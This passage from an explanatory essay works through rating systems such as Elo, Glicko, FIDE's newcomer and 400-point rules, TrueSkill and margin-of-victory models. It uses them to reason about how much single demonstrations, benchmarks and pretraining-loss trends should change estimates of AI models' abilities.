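| 40 | New players, until they have completed 30 games; juniors rated under 2300 | 17 | 59 points |
| 20 | Players who have always been under 2400 | 35 | 42 points |
| 10 | Players who have ever reached 2400 | 70 | 29 points |

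New players' ratings rest on few games, and juniors often improve quickly, so a high K makes sense for both. Players who have reached 2400 have usually played many games, and they keep the low K even if their rating later drops. Szczecinski's simulations with 30 players support the error formula. He measured a typical error of 42 points at an average K of 20, as predicted, and 76 points at a K of 60, where the formula predicted 72.

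Even the lowest K, 10, leaves noticeable noise in the ratings. According to Szczecinski, neighbouring players in FIDE's top 20 were less than 20 points apart in March 2026. By his formula, a player with a 20-point lead at that K is the stronger one only about 68% of the time.

FIDE also limits how far a rating can move in each monthly rating period. If K times the number of games exceeds 700, officials lower K until it doesn't. Without this cap, a busy month could push a rating too far, because officials compare every game with the rating from the start of the month. A junior who is 200 points underrated and plays 30 games against opponents with the same listed rating would average 0.76 points per game instead of the predicted 0.50. With K at 40, the junior's rating would rise by 312 points, well past their true strength. The cap lowers K to 23, so the rating rises by 179 points.

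A commentator who changes their mind a lot after every demonstration is like a rating with a high K. They notice a real jump in ability early but are often badly wrong the rest of the time.

### Glicko and uncertain ratings

FIDE's categories only roughly reflect how uncertain a rating is. The statistician Mark Glickman writes in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000) that the fundamental weakness of Elo's system is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. He had designed his own system, Glicko, in the mid-1990s, and published the method behind it in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999). Glicko gives each player a rating *r* and a rating deviation RD, the standard deviation of the rating. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 has a true strength between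 about 1400 and 1600 with 95% probability.

After a set of games against opponents *j*, the new values are:

new rating = *r* + *q* / (1/RD² + 1/*d*²) × Σ *g*ⱼ (*s*ⱼ − *E*ⱼ)

new RD = √(1 / (1/RD² + 1/*d*²))

These use three further formulas:

*g*ⱼ = 1 / √(1 + 3*q*²RDⱼ² / π²)

*E*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*ⱼ(*r* − *r*ⱼ) / 400))

1/*d*² = *q*² Σ *g*ⱼ² *E*ⱼ (1 − *E*ⱼ)

Σ means the sum over all the games. The score *s*ⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *E*ⱼ is the expected score, so the brackets in the first formula contain Elo's subtraction. The fraction in front replaces K and, unlike K, depends on the player's own RD.

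The factor *g*ⱼ depends on how uncertain the opponent's rating is. It is 1 for an opponent whose strength is known exactly, 0.99 for an RD of 50 and 0.72 for an RD of 300. It pulls the expected score towards one half, because an opponent listed at 1900 with an RD of 300 might really be a 1600 player. It also shrinks the difference between the actual and expected scores. The correspondence chess federation, whose own system extends Glicko, reasons that a result against an opponent who has played only a few rated games shouldn't change a rating much (ICCF, 2025).

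The quantity *d* measures how noisy the games are as evidence about the player's strength. The term *E*(1 − *E*) is largest, at 0.25, when both sides have an even chance, so games between evenly matched players measure strength most precisely. Mismatches are less informative because the result is usually the same whatever the player's exact strength.

Now suppose a player rated 1500 beats an opponent rated 1900 whose RD is 50. The formulas give *g* = 0.988, an expected score of 0.093 and *d* = 605. If the winner's own RD is 200, the fraction in front is about 208, and the gain is

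208 × 0.988 × (1 − 0.093) = 186 points

If the winner's RD is 50, the fraction is only 14.3 and the gain is 13 points. Under Elo's rule with K at 20, both winners would gain 18. (Glicko takes a mathematical shortcut here. A full Bayesian calculation from the same starting point gives the first winner about 170 points.)

If the opponent's RD is 300 instead of 50, the first winner gains 128 points instead of 186.

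### Ratings as a Kalman filter

Engineers face the same problem when they track a moving object with an unreliable sensor. Their standard tool is the Kalman filter, which mixes the previous estimate with each new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (measurement − old estimate)

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Glicko's update for one game has this form, with RD² as the prior variance and *d*² as the noise variance. Treated as a measurement, the upset win would put the player 1,885 points above the old rating. That measurement gets a small weight because its noise has a standard deviation of 605 points.

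| RD before the game | Weight on the result | Gain | RD after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.9% | 186 | 190 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 50 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 13 | 49.8 |

Reducing the RD to a quarter reduces the weight to about a fifteenth, because the formula squares the RD. A spectacular win moves the first player's rating by 186 points but, as the last column shows, removes only 5% of the uncertainty.

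In *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), Szczecinski and Tihon derive Elo, Glicko and Microsoft's TrueSkill as simplified versions of the same Kalman filter. Elo is the version in which every player's rating always has the same variance. In *How to extend Elo* (2021), Ingram explains why this can work. When people play regularly, each game reduces the uncertainty about their strength, and the time between games adds some back because their strength can change. Eventually the two effects balance, the variance stops changing, and a constant K is appropriate.

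ICCF gives an example of this balance. A player with a rating of 1900 and an RD of 80 beats one opponent, draws with another and loses to a third. The rating rises to 1904 and the RD falls to 78. The RD then increases with time, reaching 82 by the next rating period, so three games were not quite enough to keep the rating as precise as before.

Tracking uncertainty doesn't always improve predictions. Szczecinski and Tihon simulated a season in which five of twenty players were replaced by newcomers partway through. Methods that tracked each player's variance predicted results better at the start of the season and after the replacements. When luck decided most games, methods with a constant step did about as well. In real ice hockey, American football and English football, the average difference was negligible, but in the 2009–10 Premier League season, ratings that tracked variance settled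 in about 50 days, while ratings with a constant step took about 200.

### The same demonstration for two AI models

For an AI model, the prior variance is how unsure an evaluator is about the model's ability at the kind of task in the demonstration. The noise is everything else that could have produced the result, such as luck or expert help. Suppose two models each fix a software bug that the evaluator thought they had a 9% chance of fixing. The first comes from a new company and has attempted only a handful of similar bugs, while the second has attempted thousands. If the evaluator's deviation is 200 points for the first model and 50 for the second, the fix raises the first model's chance on another bug of equal difficulty to about 23%, and the second's to only about 10%.

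Sports leagues mostly rate teams with long records, which may be why tracking uncertainty helps them so little. AI companies replace their models every few months, so evaluators more often have few results to work from, like someone rating players at the start of a season.

One weakness of the comparison is that demonstrations have no difficulty ratings. An evaluator using Glicko could treat the task as an opponent with a large RD. Someone unsure how hard a problem was should revise less than someone who is sure, just as the winner in the example gained 128 points instead of 186. But nobody knows what RD to give the Riemann hypothesis, and a guess could be badly wrong.

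It is also hard to say when a model counts as heavily tested. A chess player's thousand games are all chess, but a model may have answered a hundred thousand exam questions without ever having spent a month on a research problem. The evaluator's deviation is then small for exams but large for research, so a research demonstration should count almost as much as it would for a new model. Even in tennis, one number per player loses information. Over two seasons of men's professional matches, Ingram correctly predicted 63.7% of winners with Elo, 63.5% with Glicko, and 65.8% with his best model, which extended Elo to allow for different skills on different surfaces, among other things.

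Ratings also need a complete record of results, which AI companies have no duty to provide. FIDE requires organisers to register a tournament at least three days before it begins, or thirty days if a player rated above 2700 takes part, so organisers can't see the results before deciding whether the tournament counts towards ratings.

Glicko represents uncertainty with a single bell curve, and its formulas reduce the RD after every game, however surprising the result. Beliefs about AI models often have two peaks instead, because the model either has some essential skill or lacks it. When the evaluator who started at 20% rose to 50% after one success, Augenblick and Rabin's measure of uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.25. A surprising demonstration can therefore leave a careful observer both more impressed and less sure. Glickman's later systems allow for something similar by increasing a player's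 RD when the results don't fit the rating.

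## Newcomers, and players whose strength has changed

Elo and Glicko both revise an existing rating, but a player at their first tournament doesn't have one, and neither does an AI model on the day of its release. Someone has to choose a starting value, and that choice can matter as much as the results when there are only a few of them.

### A first chess rating

FIDE publishes a first rating once a player has completed five games against rated opponents, in one or more tournaments within 26 months. Officials work out the share of points the player scored, convert it to a rating difference with a table, and add that to the opponents' average rating. For example, a score of 60% adds 72 rating points.

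This method fails for a perfect score, because the results don't distinguish a player 500 points stronger than their opponents from one 5,000 points stronger. FIDE's table assigns a perfect score a notional difference of 800 points, so a newcomer who beat five opponents rated 1800 would start at 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

The federation avoids this by adding two imaginary games against opponents rated 1800 and counting both as draws. The newcomer now has 6 points from 7 games, or 0.86, which the table converts to 309 points. The first rating is therefore 1800 + 309 = 2109. The current rules date from March 2024, when the federation changed the calculation and set the lowest possible rating at 1400 (FIDE, *New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). The table shows how the imaginary draws affect other scores against the same opponents.

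| Points from five games | Rating without the draws | Rating with the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2600 | 2109 |
| 4 | 2040 | 1958 |
| 3 | 1872 | 1850 |
| 1 | 1560 | 1642 |

The draws act as a prior belief about newcomers. They add one point and two games to the record. A uniform prior has exactly the same effect on an estimated success rate, so an evaluator who started from one would also expect a rate of 6/7 after five successes. With the logistic curve, the two draws are equivalent to a belief that a newcomer's rating is about 1800, with a standard deviation of about 315 points. In *Glicko-boost*, Glickman searched for the starting values that best predicted a large set of chess results and found a rating of 1946 and a deviation of 250. Other deviations predicted the results about equally well.

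The prior matters less as real games accumulate. Ten wins out of ten against the same opponents would give 2201, but FIDE caps first ratings at 2200. The cap has little lasting effect on a very strong newcomer's rating, because a K of 40 closes most of the gap within about 17 games.

FIDE also disregards a newcomer's first event if they score zero in it, which is harder to defend. Suppose someone loses all five games in their first event and scores one point from five in their second, with every opponent rated 1800. FIDE gives them 1642, but counting all ten games would give 1527. Leaving out a newcomer's worst event raises their rating, just as leaving a model's failures unreported raises its reputation.

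TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for its Xbox Live gaming service, keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player, but the leaderboard uses a cautious figure, the mean minus three standard deviations. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 99.9% chance that a player's true skill is above this figure. New players start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, so their cautious figure is 0, and it usually rises as games reduce the uncertainty.

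On the chess scale, a newcomer rated 2109 with a deviation of 200 would have a cautious figure (the rating minus three deviations) of 1509. An established player rated 1900 with a deviation of 50 would have 1750 and rank higher, even though the newcomer has about an 84% chance of being the stronger player. Arena leaderboards have their own safeguards for new models, such as vote minimums and "preliminary" labels.

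The cautious figure suits a buyer who would suffer from choosing an overrated model. For someone checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack, underrating it is the dangerous mistake. They should use the mean *plus* a few standard deviations, which is very high for an untested model.

### What to expect of a new AI model

FIDE uses the same prior for every newcomer, but evaluators usually know more about a new AI model. They can look at its predecessor, the developer's other models, or how fast the field is improving.

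A new model's predecessor is often a good guide to its ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its list of leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 two months later. Each score is uncertain by at least two points in either direction, so a forecast of no change would have been off by less than the margin of error.

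A model's predecessor is a poor guide to its capabilities when the developer has changed how it trains its models. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely.

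Version numbers can also mislead, because a higher number doesn't always mean a larger training run. GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor, according to an Epoch estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

An evaluator can also add the developer's usual rate of improvement to the predecessor's score. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 158.6. A straight line through the scores of GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 Pro predicts 158.5, but a line through GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and GPT-5.2 Pro predicts 161.2. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and a company seldom has many more from models trained the same way.

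The industry trend is based on more models, but it can hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the leading ECI scores by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. Between those dates, anyone relying on the industry trend would have overestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and just afterwards anyone relying on Anthropic's own record would have underestimated it.

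The choice of prior also affects how people explain a surprise. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR said that AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent acceleration but cited no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks why the acceleration shouldn't simply be the speed-up from reasoning models, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. Someone who expected Anthropic to catch up would find the acceleration less surprising and have less reason to attribute it to AI.

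For most new models, the best starting point is the predecessor's score plus the developer's recent rate of improvement, with a much wider spread if the training method has changed. A company's first model has no predecessor, so the only starting point is the industry trend. If that trend is based on record-setting models, an evaluator should start well below it, since most new models don't set records.

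### Testing whether a player has improved

A player with a long record may also start doing much better than their rating predicts. They may have been lucky, the rating may have been wrong all along, or they may have improved. An AI model doesn't improve between tests unless its developer changes it, though better prompts and tools can raise its scores. But people also hold beliefs about "Claude" or "OpenAI's models", which are names for series of models that do change.

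Under ordinary Glicko, a player with a small rating deviation (RD) moves slowly even after an extraordinary month. Glickman designed Glicko-boost, his entry in the Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge, to catch players who are improving quickly. Each month it works as follows:

1. Update every player's rating and RD from the month's games with Glicko's formulas, allowing 30 points for the advantage of playing White.
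2. Return to the starting ratings and update them again, this time using the opponents' new ratings from step 1.
3. Calculate a z-score for each player. If it is above 1.96, widen that player's starting RD.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 from the original ratings, with the widened RDs.
5. Increase everyone's RD slightly for the time that passes before the next month.

The z-score compares a player's surplus of points with the surplus that luck could easily produce:

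z = Σ *g*ⱼ (*s*ⱼ − *E*ⱼ) / √(Σ *g*ⱼ² *E*ⱼ (1 − *E*ⱼ))

The top line adds up the differences between actual and expected scores, giving less weight to opponents with uncertain ratings. The bottom line is the standard deviation of that sum. Over many games, a correctly rated player will exceed 1.96 by luck about 2.5% of the time. For a player who exceeds it, the widened deviation is

new starting RD = RD × (1 + 0.201 × (z − 1.96)) + 17.5

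Glickman found 0.201 and 17.5 by searching for values that predicted later games well. A z-score of 3 raises a player's RD from 50 to about 78. Because Glicko squares the RD, the month's results can then count more than twice as much as they would have without the increase.

Glickman illustrates the method with an invented tournament. Player H has a rating of 2075 and an RD of 120, while the other seven players are rated between 2250 and 2300. H scores 5.5 points from six games. Step 1 raises H's rating to 2280, and step 2 accounts for the opponents' results and lowers it to 2265. Without a boost, 2265 would be the final rating.

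H is the only player whose z-score exceeds the threshold, so H's starting RD rises from 120 to 153.1. Running the two updates again from 2075 gives H a rating of 2330, a gain of 255 points instead of 190. H's final RD is 112 instead of 97, so the new rating is also less certain than it would have been without the boost.

Some boosts will go to players who were only lucky. If 50 players in a thousand have improved and half of them exceed the threshold, but about 24 of the other 950 also exceed it, nearly half of the boosts are mistakes. Glicko-boost limits the effect of these mistakes by widening the RD and otherwise using the ordinary formulas, so a lucky player's rating can fall back quickly.

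The boost applies only to unexpectedly good results. Glickman tried a version that also widened the RD after very bad results, and it predicted games slightly better, but he thought it would be politically unwise to speed up a player's decline. That concern doesn't apply to AI models, so an evaluator should increase uncertainty after unexpected failures as well as unexpected successes.

His earlier Glicko-2 responds to both improvement and decline, and has no threshold. It gives each player a third number, the volatility, which measures how erratic their results have been. Glickman explains that when results keep differing from what the rating predicts, Glicko-2 changes the rating by more than usual and increases its uncertainty. The rating settles again once the results become consistent.

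None of this works well with a single result. A win that had a 20% chance gives a z-score of 2, just over the threshold, but a correctly rated player would get such a win one time in five. The 2.5% figure holds only over many games. A player who has improved by 200 points needs about 14 games against opponents who share their listed rating before their average z-score reaches 1.96, and one who has improved by 100 points needs about 49. A single demonstration can show that an estimate of a model was too low, but it takes a series of results to distinguish luck from a change in the pace of progress.

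METR's estimates of AI models' time horizons are an example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that only six data points supported the faster rate. A later update with more models put the doubling time at about three and a half months, which means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The early suspicion was right, but six data points justified only a modest change of belief until the later models confirmed it.

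A change of pace can also appear in one measure and not in another. Epoch AI compared straight trend lines with bent ones on four measures of capability and found that one, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

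### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI published measurements that suggested a much larger change of pace. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted AI developers to compare their pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. He conceded in the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

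*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same throughout a test text, and averages the results to get the loss. A lower loss is better.

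OpenAI's series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 17% a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

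The factor of seven is uncertain. METR now puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. But that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't easily explain a fall that began much later, in 2026. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. By his reading, the loss barely changed for nearly three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2.

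Even if the fall in loss is real, its pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

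Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll's report on METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI's long flat stretch looks more like a problem at one company than a limit on the whole field.

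A lasting acceleration and a period of catching up would both produce a steep fall in 2026. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore near 1, although the data make luck an unlikely explanation. Later data would distinguish them, since the steep fall would continue only if the acceleration were lasting.

Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own index, also show no break at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Techkoll, which summarises their note, stresses that this is a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the example of GPT-4o and o3, and Kaplan likewise points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

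Pretraining loss seems to miss much of the progress in AI models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights while holding their pretraining loss constant. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of OpenAI's models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls implies a much smaller change in the overall pace of progress.

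The loss of OpenAI's next pretrained model has two likely outcomes. If the model arrives six months after the last one, its loss should be about 0.078 lower at the new pace, but only 0.011 lower if the company has finished catching up and returns to its old pace. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would expect an average fall of about 0.045, but neither explanation predicts that result, so they should keep both possibilities open. A result close to either figure would then justify a large change of belief, as long as the measurement error is small compared with the gap between them.

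## How much an easy win or a lopsided win should count

A contest that one side wins 99% of the time is usually less informative than a defeat of OpenAI's next model should be. The favourite nearly always wins, whether or not its rating is a little too high.

### Easy wins and rare upsets

In Glicko's formulas, the average information a game gives about the players' strength is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favourite's expected score. This is 0.25 for an even game and 0.0099 when the favourite wins 99% of the time, so the lopsided game gives about a twenty-fifth as much information.

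| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score | *p*(1 − *p*) | Games needed to match one even game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3.0 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 25.5 |

These averages combine two very different results. An evaluator might suspect that a player is 200 points weaker than listed. If the player is listed 800 points above the opponent and wins, the likelihood ratio for the suspicion is 0.98, which changes almost nothing. If the player loses, the ratio is 3.1. In an even game, a win has a ratio of 0.48 and a loss 1.5. The upset is therefore stronger evidence than either result of an even game, but at the listed ratings it happens only once in a hundred games.

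A big upset also needs checking before anyone acts on it. If officials recorded the wrong winner in 1% of games, half the apparent defeats of 99% favourites would be recording errors. An astonishing result from an AI model needs checking for the same reason, which is partly why the computer checks of the Riemann proof mattered so much.

### FIDE's 400-point rule

FIDE's rule of counting any rating gap above 400 points as 400 used to apply to top grandmasters too. Under that rule, their expected score could never exceed 92%, so with a K-factor of 10 they gained at least 0.8 rating points from every win, however weak the opponent.

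In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, showed how useful this could be. He needed 40 classical games to qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, so he entered the Iowa Open and the Louisiana State Championship, which he called "Mickey Mouse" tournaments. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that he gained nine points from 11 wins, some against players rated as low as 1800. The guaranteed minimum for 11 wins accounts for 8.8 of those points.

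On 1 October FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, announced the change by writing "No more farming." He said Nakamura had prompted it, but at least five other players at that level had also regularly entered events full of very weak opponents.

The grandmaster David Howell replied that farming had never been a big problem and that the change would hurt professionals who earn their living from open tournaments. He would have set a minimum average rating for opponents in the Candidates race instead. Levy Rozman, who runs the largest chess channel on YouTube, pointed out that elite events are invitation-only, so players need open tournaments to earn the rating that gets them invited.

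Bartłomiej Macieja, a former Polish champion, objected on mathematical grounds that Elo's formula underestimates the weaker player's chances when the rating gap is very large, so under the new rule top players would lose points on average when they play amateurs. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* that Macieja also complained that this was the rule's fourth wording in four years. Under the version in force from 2022 until early 2024, a player could use the cap only once per tournament. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations, but argued that it hadn't needed any.

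Figures from Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, bear on Macieja's point. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes his count of 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents below 2000. The stronger players scored 96.5%. With the cap, their expected score was 92%, so they would gain an average of 0.45 rating points per game even if their strength hadn't changed. With an expected score of 100%, they would lose an average of 0.35.

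Both rules therefore break the principle that a correct rating shouldn't drift. The new one also creates a jump at the threshold. Sonas estimated that, with a typical result over 13 such games, a player just below the threshold gains about 5 points and a player just above it loses about 5. He thought a cap of 500 or 600 points might have been better, since the expected scores at those caps, 96% and 98%, would be close to the real one.

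People can make both mistakes with AI models. Someone who thinks slightly better of a model after every success, however easy, is applying the old rule. A company could raise that person's opinion as far as it liked by publishing a long series of successes that everyone expected. The opposite mistake is to be certain that a model will succeed when it succeeds 96.5% of the time, and then to be shocked by each ordinary failure.

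### Exam questions at the right level

Test designers choose questions with the same mathematics. Their logistic formula comes from item response theory, the standard statistical theory of exams:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

The information in one answer is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly and *a* is the question's discrimination, which measures how steeply that chance rises with ability. A question is therefore most useful for test-takers who have an even chance of answering it correctly, so adaptive exams choose each new question to suit the ability that the earlier answers suggest.

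If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, a hundred questions give an estimate of its ability with a standard error of about 35 points on the chess rating scale. If its chance is 99%, the standard error is about 175 points. A second model 200 points stronger would score on average 76% instead of 50% on the harder test, but 99.7% instead of 99% on the easier one, a difference too small to detect reliably with a hundred questions.

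A benchmark that was informative for last year's models can therefore be nearly useless for this year's, even though the questions are the same. A benchmark that is far too hard doesn't separate models either, because they all fail. But the first success on such a test is unexpected, and it justifies a large change in beliefs about the model if luck is an unlikely explanation.

Luck can often explain a correct answer on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that knows nothing answers a quarter of the questions correctly. If a stronger model has an even chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses, it gets 62.5% right. A correct answer then favors the stronger model by a likelihood ratio of only 2.5, however hard the question is. Guessing doesn't limit the ratio in this way for a correct proof of a hard theorem, because a model can't guess a long formal proof.

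A hard question also needs to discriminate between able and weak models. If it is hard because its wording is ambiguous, able models may do no better on it than weak ones. Doubling a question's discrimination, *a*, quadruples the information it gives when its difficulty matches the model's ability, so a few good questions can give more information than many poor ones.

### Counting the size of a win

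A win in chess has no size, but a football team can win by one point or by thirty. Ignoring the difference wastes information if better teams tend to win by more. In 2014 Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight published ratings for the National Football League (NFL) that multiply Elo's usual update, with K at 20, by

ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × the winner's rating lead)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lead is negative if the underdog wins. The table gives the multiplier for three margins, with the resulting gain in rating points in brackets.

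| Margin | Favourite wins, 200 points ahead | Even teams | Underdog wins, 200 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.64 (3) | 0.69 (7) | 0.76 (12) |
| 10 points | 2.20 (11) | 2.40 (24) | 2.64 (40) |
| 30 points | 3.15 (15) | 3.43 (34) | 3.78 (57) |

The logarithm makes each additional point count for less. Raising the margin from 1 point to 10 multiplies the update by about 3.5, but raising it from 10 to 30 multiplies it by only 1.4. *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!* (Paine, 2015) reprints Silver's example of a team that is already ahead 28–0, where a fifth touchdown adds little to what the first four showed.

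Other systems reach a similar result by different means. KenPom's *Pomeroy ratings FAQ* describes a limit of around 16 points on the margin in college basketball. The Massey ratings convert each score to a probability that the winner is the better team. The CIF Southern Section (2019), which runs high-school sports in part of California, gives the examples of 58% for a narrow win and 98% for a blowout. A probability can't exceed 100%, so running up the score soon stops helping.

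The second part of FiveThirtyEight's formula corrects for favourites winning by larger margins as well as more often. In ordinary Elo, a favourite's frequent small rating gains balance its rare large drops. If big wins count extra, the gains become too large, and the favourite's rating starts to rise even if it was already correct.

Morse, in *Autocorrelation in Elo ratings*, shows where the numbers come from. Using 18 NFL seasons, he estimated by eye that the logarithm term averages about 2.2 plus a thousandth of the rating lead when a team wins, and 2.2 minus a thousandth of the lead when it loses. For a team 200 points ahead, that is 2.4 after a win and 2.0 after a loss. Without a correction, the team's rating would rise by an average of 1.5 points per game even if it was exactly right. The correction reduces the 2.4 to 2.2 and raises the 2.0 to 2.2, so the drift disappears. (Morse worried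 that he had ignored a term for the odds of winning. But that term cancels out, because a favourite's gain per win is smaller by the same factor by which its wins are more frequent.)

How much to discount a lopsided win seems to depend on the sport. Silver's earlier college basketball ratings gave less and less credit for each extra point in the winning margin, partly because teams with a big lead send in their reserves. His newer system doesn't do this, according to Silver Bulletin's *Introducing COOPER*. It compares the actual margin with the expected one, so a favourite gets no credit for winning by as much as expected.

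### Whether margin improves predictions

Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, object that there is no obvious formula for a margin multiplier, and that adding one doesn't help predict the score. They change the definition of a win instead. A team "wins" at a handicap of seven if it beats its opponent by more than seven points. They run Elo separately for every handicap, which gives each team a series of ratings, and use those ratings to calculate the probability of any margin.

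In NFL games, the method's predictions of the margin were typically off by slightly more than Las Vegas betting lines, which also account for injuries and weather. Moreland and Superdock don't compare it with an Elo system that uses only wins, so their results don't show how much including margins helped. They also warn that ratings for very large handicaps are unreliable, since teams rarely win by that much.

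*G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) keeps a single rating but scores narrow and clear wins differently. In one version for the NFL, a win by more than ten points scores 1, while a win by ten or fewer scores about 0.70. A favourite with an expected score of 0.80 would therefore lose rating points after a narrow win, whereas under FiveThirtyEight's formula a winner always gains points.

Szczecinski set the scores using five seasons and tested them on the second half of each of the next five. In the NFL, the best version predicted 66.6% of results correctly (426 of 640 games), compared with 63.8% (408 games) for a version of Elo that used only wins, draws and losses. In English football, the versions that used margins predicted between 53.9% and 54.5% correctly, compared with 54.4% without margins. Szczecinski attributes the difference between the sports to draws, which are common in English football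 and very rare in the NFL. English matches also have few goals, so luck may account for more of the margin. Using margins slightly improved the predicted probabilities in both sports.

In tennis the evidence is mixed. The sports statistician Stephanie Kovalchik adjusts a player's rating twice after a match, once for winning or losing and once for how far the margin differed from the expected margin. *Player Ratings Tables Go Live! (2019)* reports her tests of five measures of margin on men's matches from 2016 to 2018. Four improved on standard Elo, mostly at the bigger tournaments. The fifth, the difference in sets won, did not. It adds so little information beyond who won that the system in effect counted the same evidence twice, which made its predictions overconfident.

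Tennis Abstract's *Rethinking Match Results as Probabilities*, by contrast, describes years of trying different margins without finding one that consistently improved predictions. Ingram's best tennis model beat Elo, but it also accounted for surface and tournament, so his overall result doesn't show how much margin helped.

Tennis Abstract also points out that the same margin means more in a longer match. Rafael Nadal won 58.6% of the 198 points in the 2019 French Open final. If the players had been equally good, he would have had about a 1% chance of winning that many. Novak Djokovic won 58.7% of the points in that year's Paris Masters final, but only 104 points were played, so the chance was about 5%. A player can also win a match with fewer points than his opponent. Djokovic won the 2019 Wimbledon final with 204 points to Roger Federer's 218, because he did better on the points that mattered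 most.

Margin of victory helps modestly in some sports and hardly at all in others. Even where it helps, a huge win counts only a few times as much as a narrow one.

### Margin and decoration in AI demonstrations

Some parts of a football game predict future results better than the score does. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work*, on Silver's current NFL system, lists yards gained per play, completed passes, first downs and sacks. Turnovers and penalties can decide a game but depend much more on luck, and points scored fall somewhere in between.

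Nobody seems to have done the same for AI demonstrations, which would mean recording the features of many demonstrations and checking which features predicted the models' later performance. Until someone does, any claim about which features are informative is only an argument by analogy. The argument is that a feature deserves weight if capable models produce it much more often than weaker ones do.

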